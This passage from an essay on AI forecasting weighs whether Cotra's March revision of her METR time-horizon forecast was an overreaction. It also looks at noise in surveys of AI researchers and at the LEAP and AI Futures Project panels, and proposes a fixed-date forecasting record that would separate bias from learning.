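AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months. These projects were independent of METR's estimate, and they make a horizon of only 6 or 7 hours harder to believe. But they were unusually well specified, and people publicise successes more than failures. The projects are surely some evidence of a longer horizon, though probably weaker evidence than three further measurements would be.

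Cotra also argues that the trend itself may speed up. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter pieces, so an AI system that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up. Horizons measured by the time one person would need should then start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra credits this idea to her colleague Tom Cunningham and doubts that it will fully work. Anyone who finds it persuasive has a reason to expect a horizon above 100 hours that doesn't depend on one noisy estimate. But the same reason was available in January, so it supports a higher January forecast more than it supports a sudden revision in March.

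Judged by the two trends she named, Cotra overreacted in March. Her revision is defensible, though still somewhat high, if one adds a faster trend and gives some weight to the browser and the compiler. An outsider could decide between these readings only if she had written down in January how much weight she gave to faster growth and what she would forecast after a 12-hour result.

Later results do little to show whether the January forecast or Cotra's March guess was more accurate. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November 2026 comes from a new and harder set of tasks, while Cotra's guess was about tasks like the old ones. Taken at face value, the figure would make the January forecast almost perfect and the March guess about four times too high. But if the same systems would have had a horizon four times as long on the old kind of task, the March guess was right and the January forecast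 was far too low.

### Records that would permit a diagnosis

Most surveys of AI researchers can't show whether anyone updated well, because they draw a new sample of people each time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. They also report that rewording a question, without changing the definition, can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. A change in who answered, or in how they read the question, could therefore be mistaken for a large response to news. Sarma and colleagues also find that too few forecasts have resolved to judge how well calibrated anyone is.

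Two current projects come closer to what is needed. LEAP surveys the same panel every month (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). Its members answer questions on many subjects, and they had written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts by the time of Murphy and colleagues' paper. At the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo plan to update their forecasts every quarter using a published model. In the first three months, Kokotajlo's median date for when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Lifland attributed part of the change to METR's new set of tasks and to results from newly tested systems. An outsider can put the same inputs into the model to see how much of the revision it explains. Neither project combines an explicit model with a panel and range of questions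 like LEAP's.

A record that could separate bias from learning would contain forecasts of many series, made by the same people at fixed dates. Each forecast would include a range, the trends the forecaster was considering and a weight for each trend. Some series should have nothing to do with AI, such as the cost of hydrogen, because results on a hundred AI benchmarks may reflect only one or two separate surprises. The organisers would choose the questions in advance and publish every result, including those for milestones that hadn't been reached.

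Such a record would also need to run for years. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relationship with their views on long-run risks, and in the AI Digest's survey, those who expected very capable machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence of whose long-run prior to trust. LEAP could start now by asking its members, before METR tests the next system, what they would forecast for the end of 2027 if that system's time horizon were measured at 20, 40 or 80 hours.
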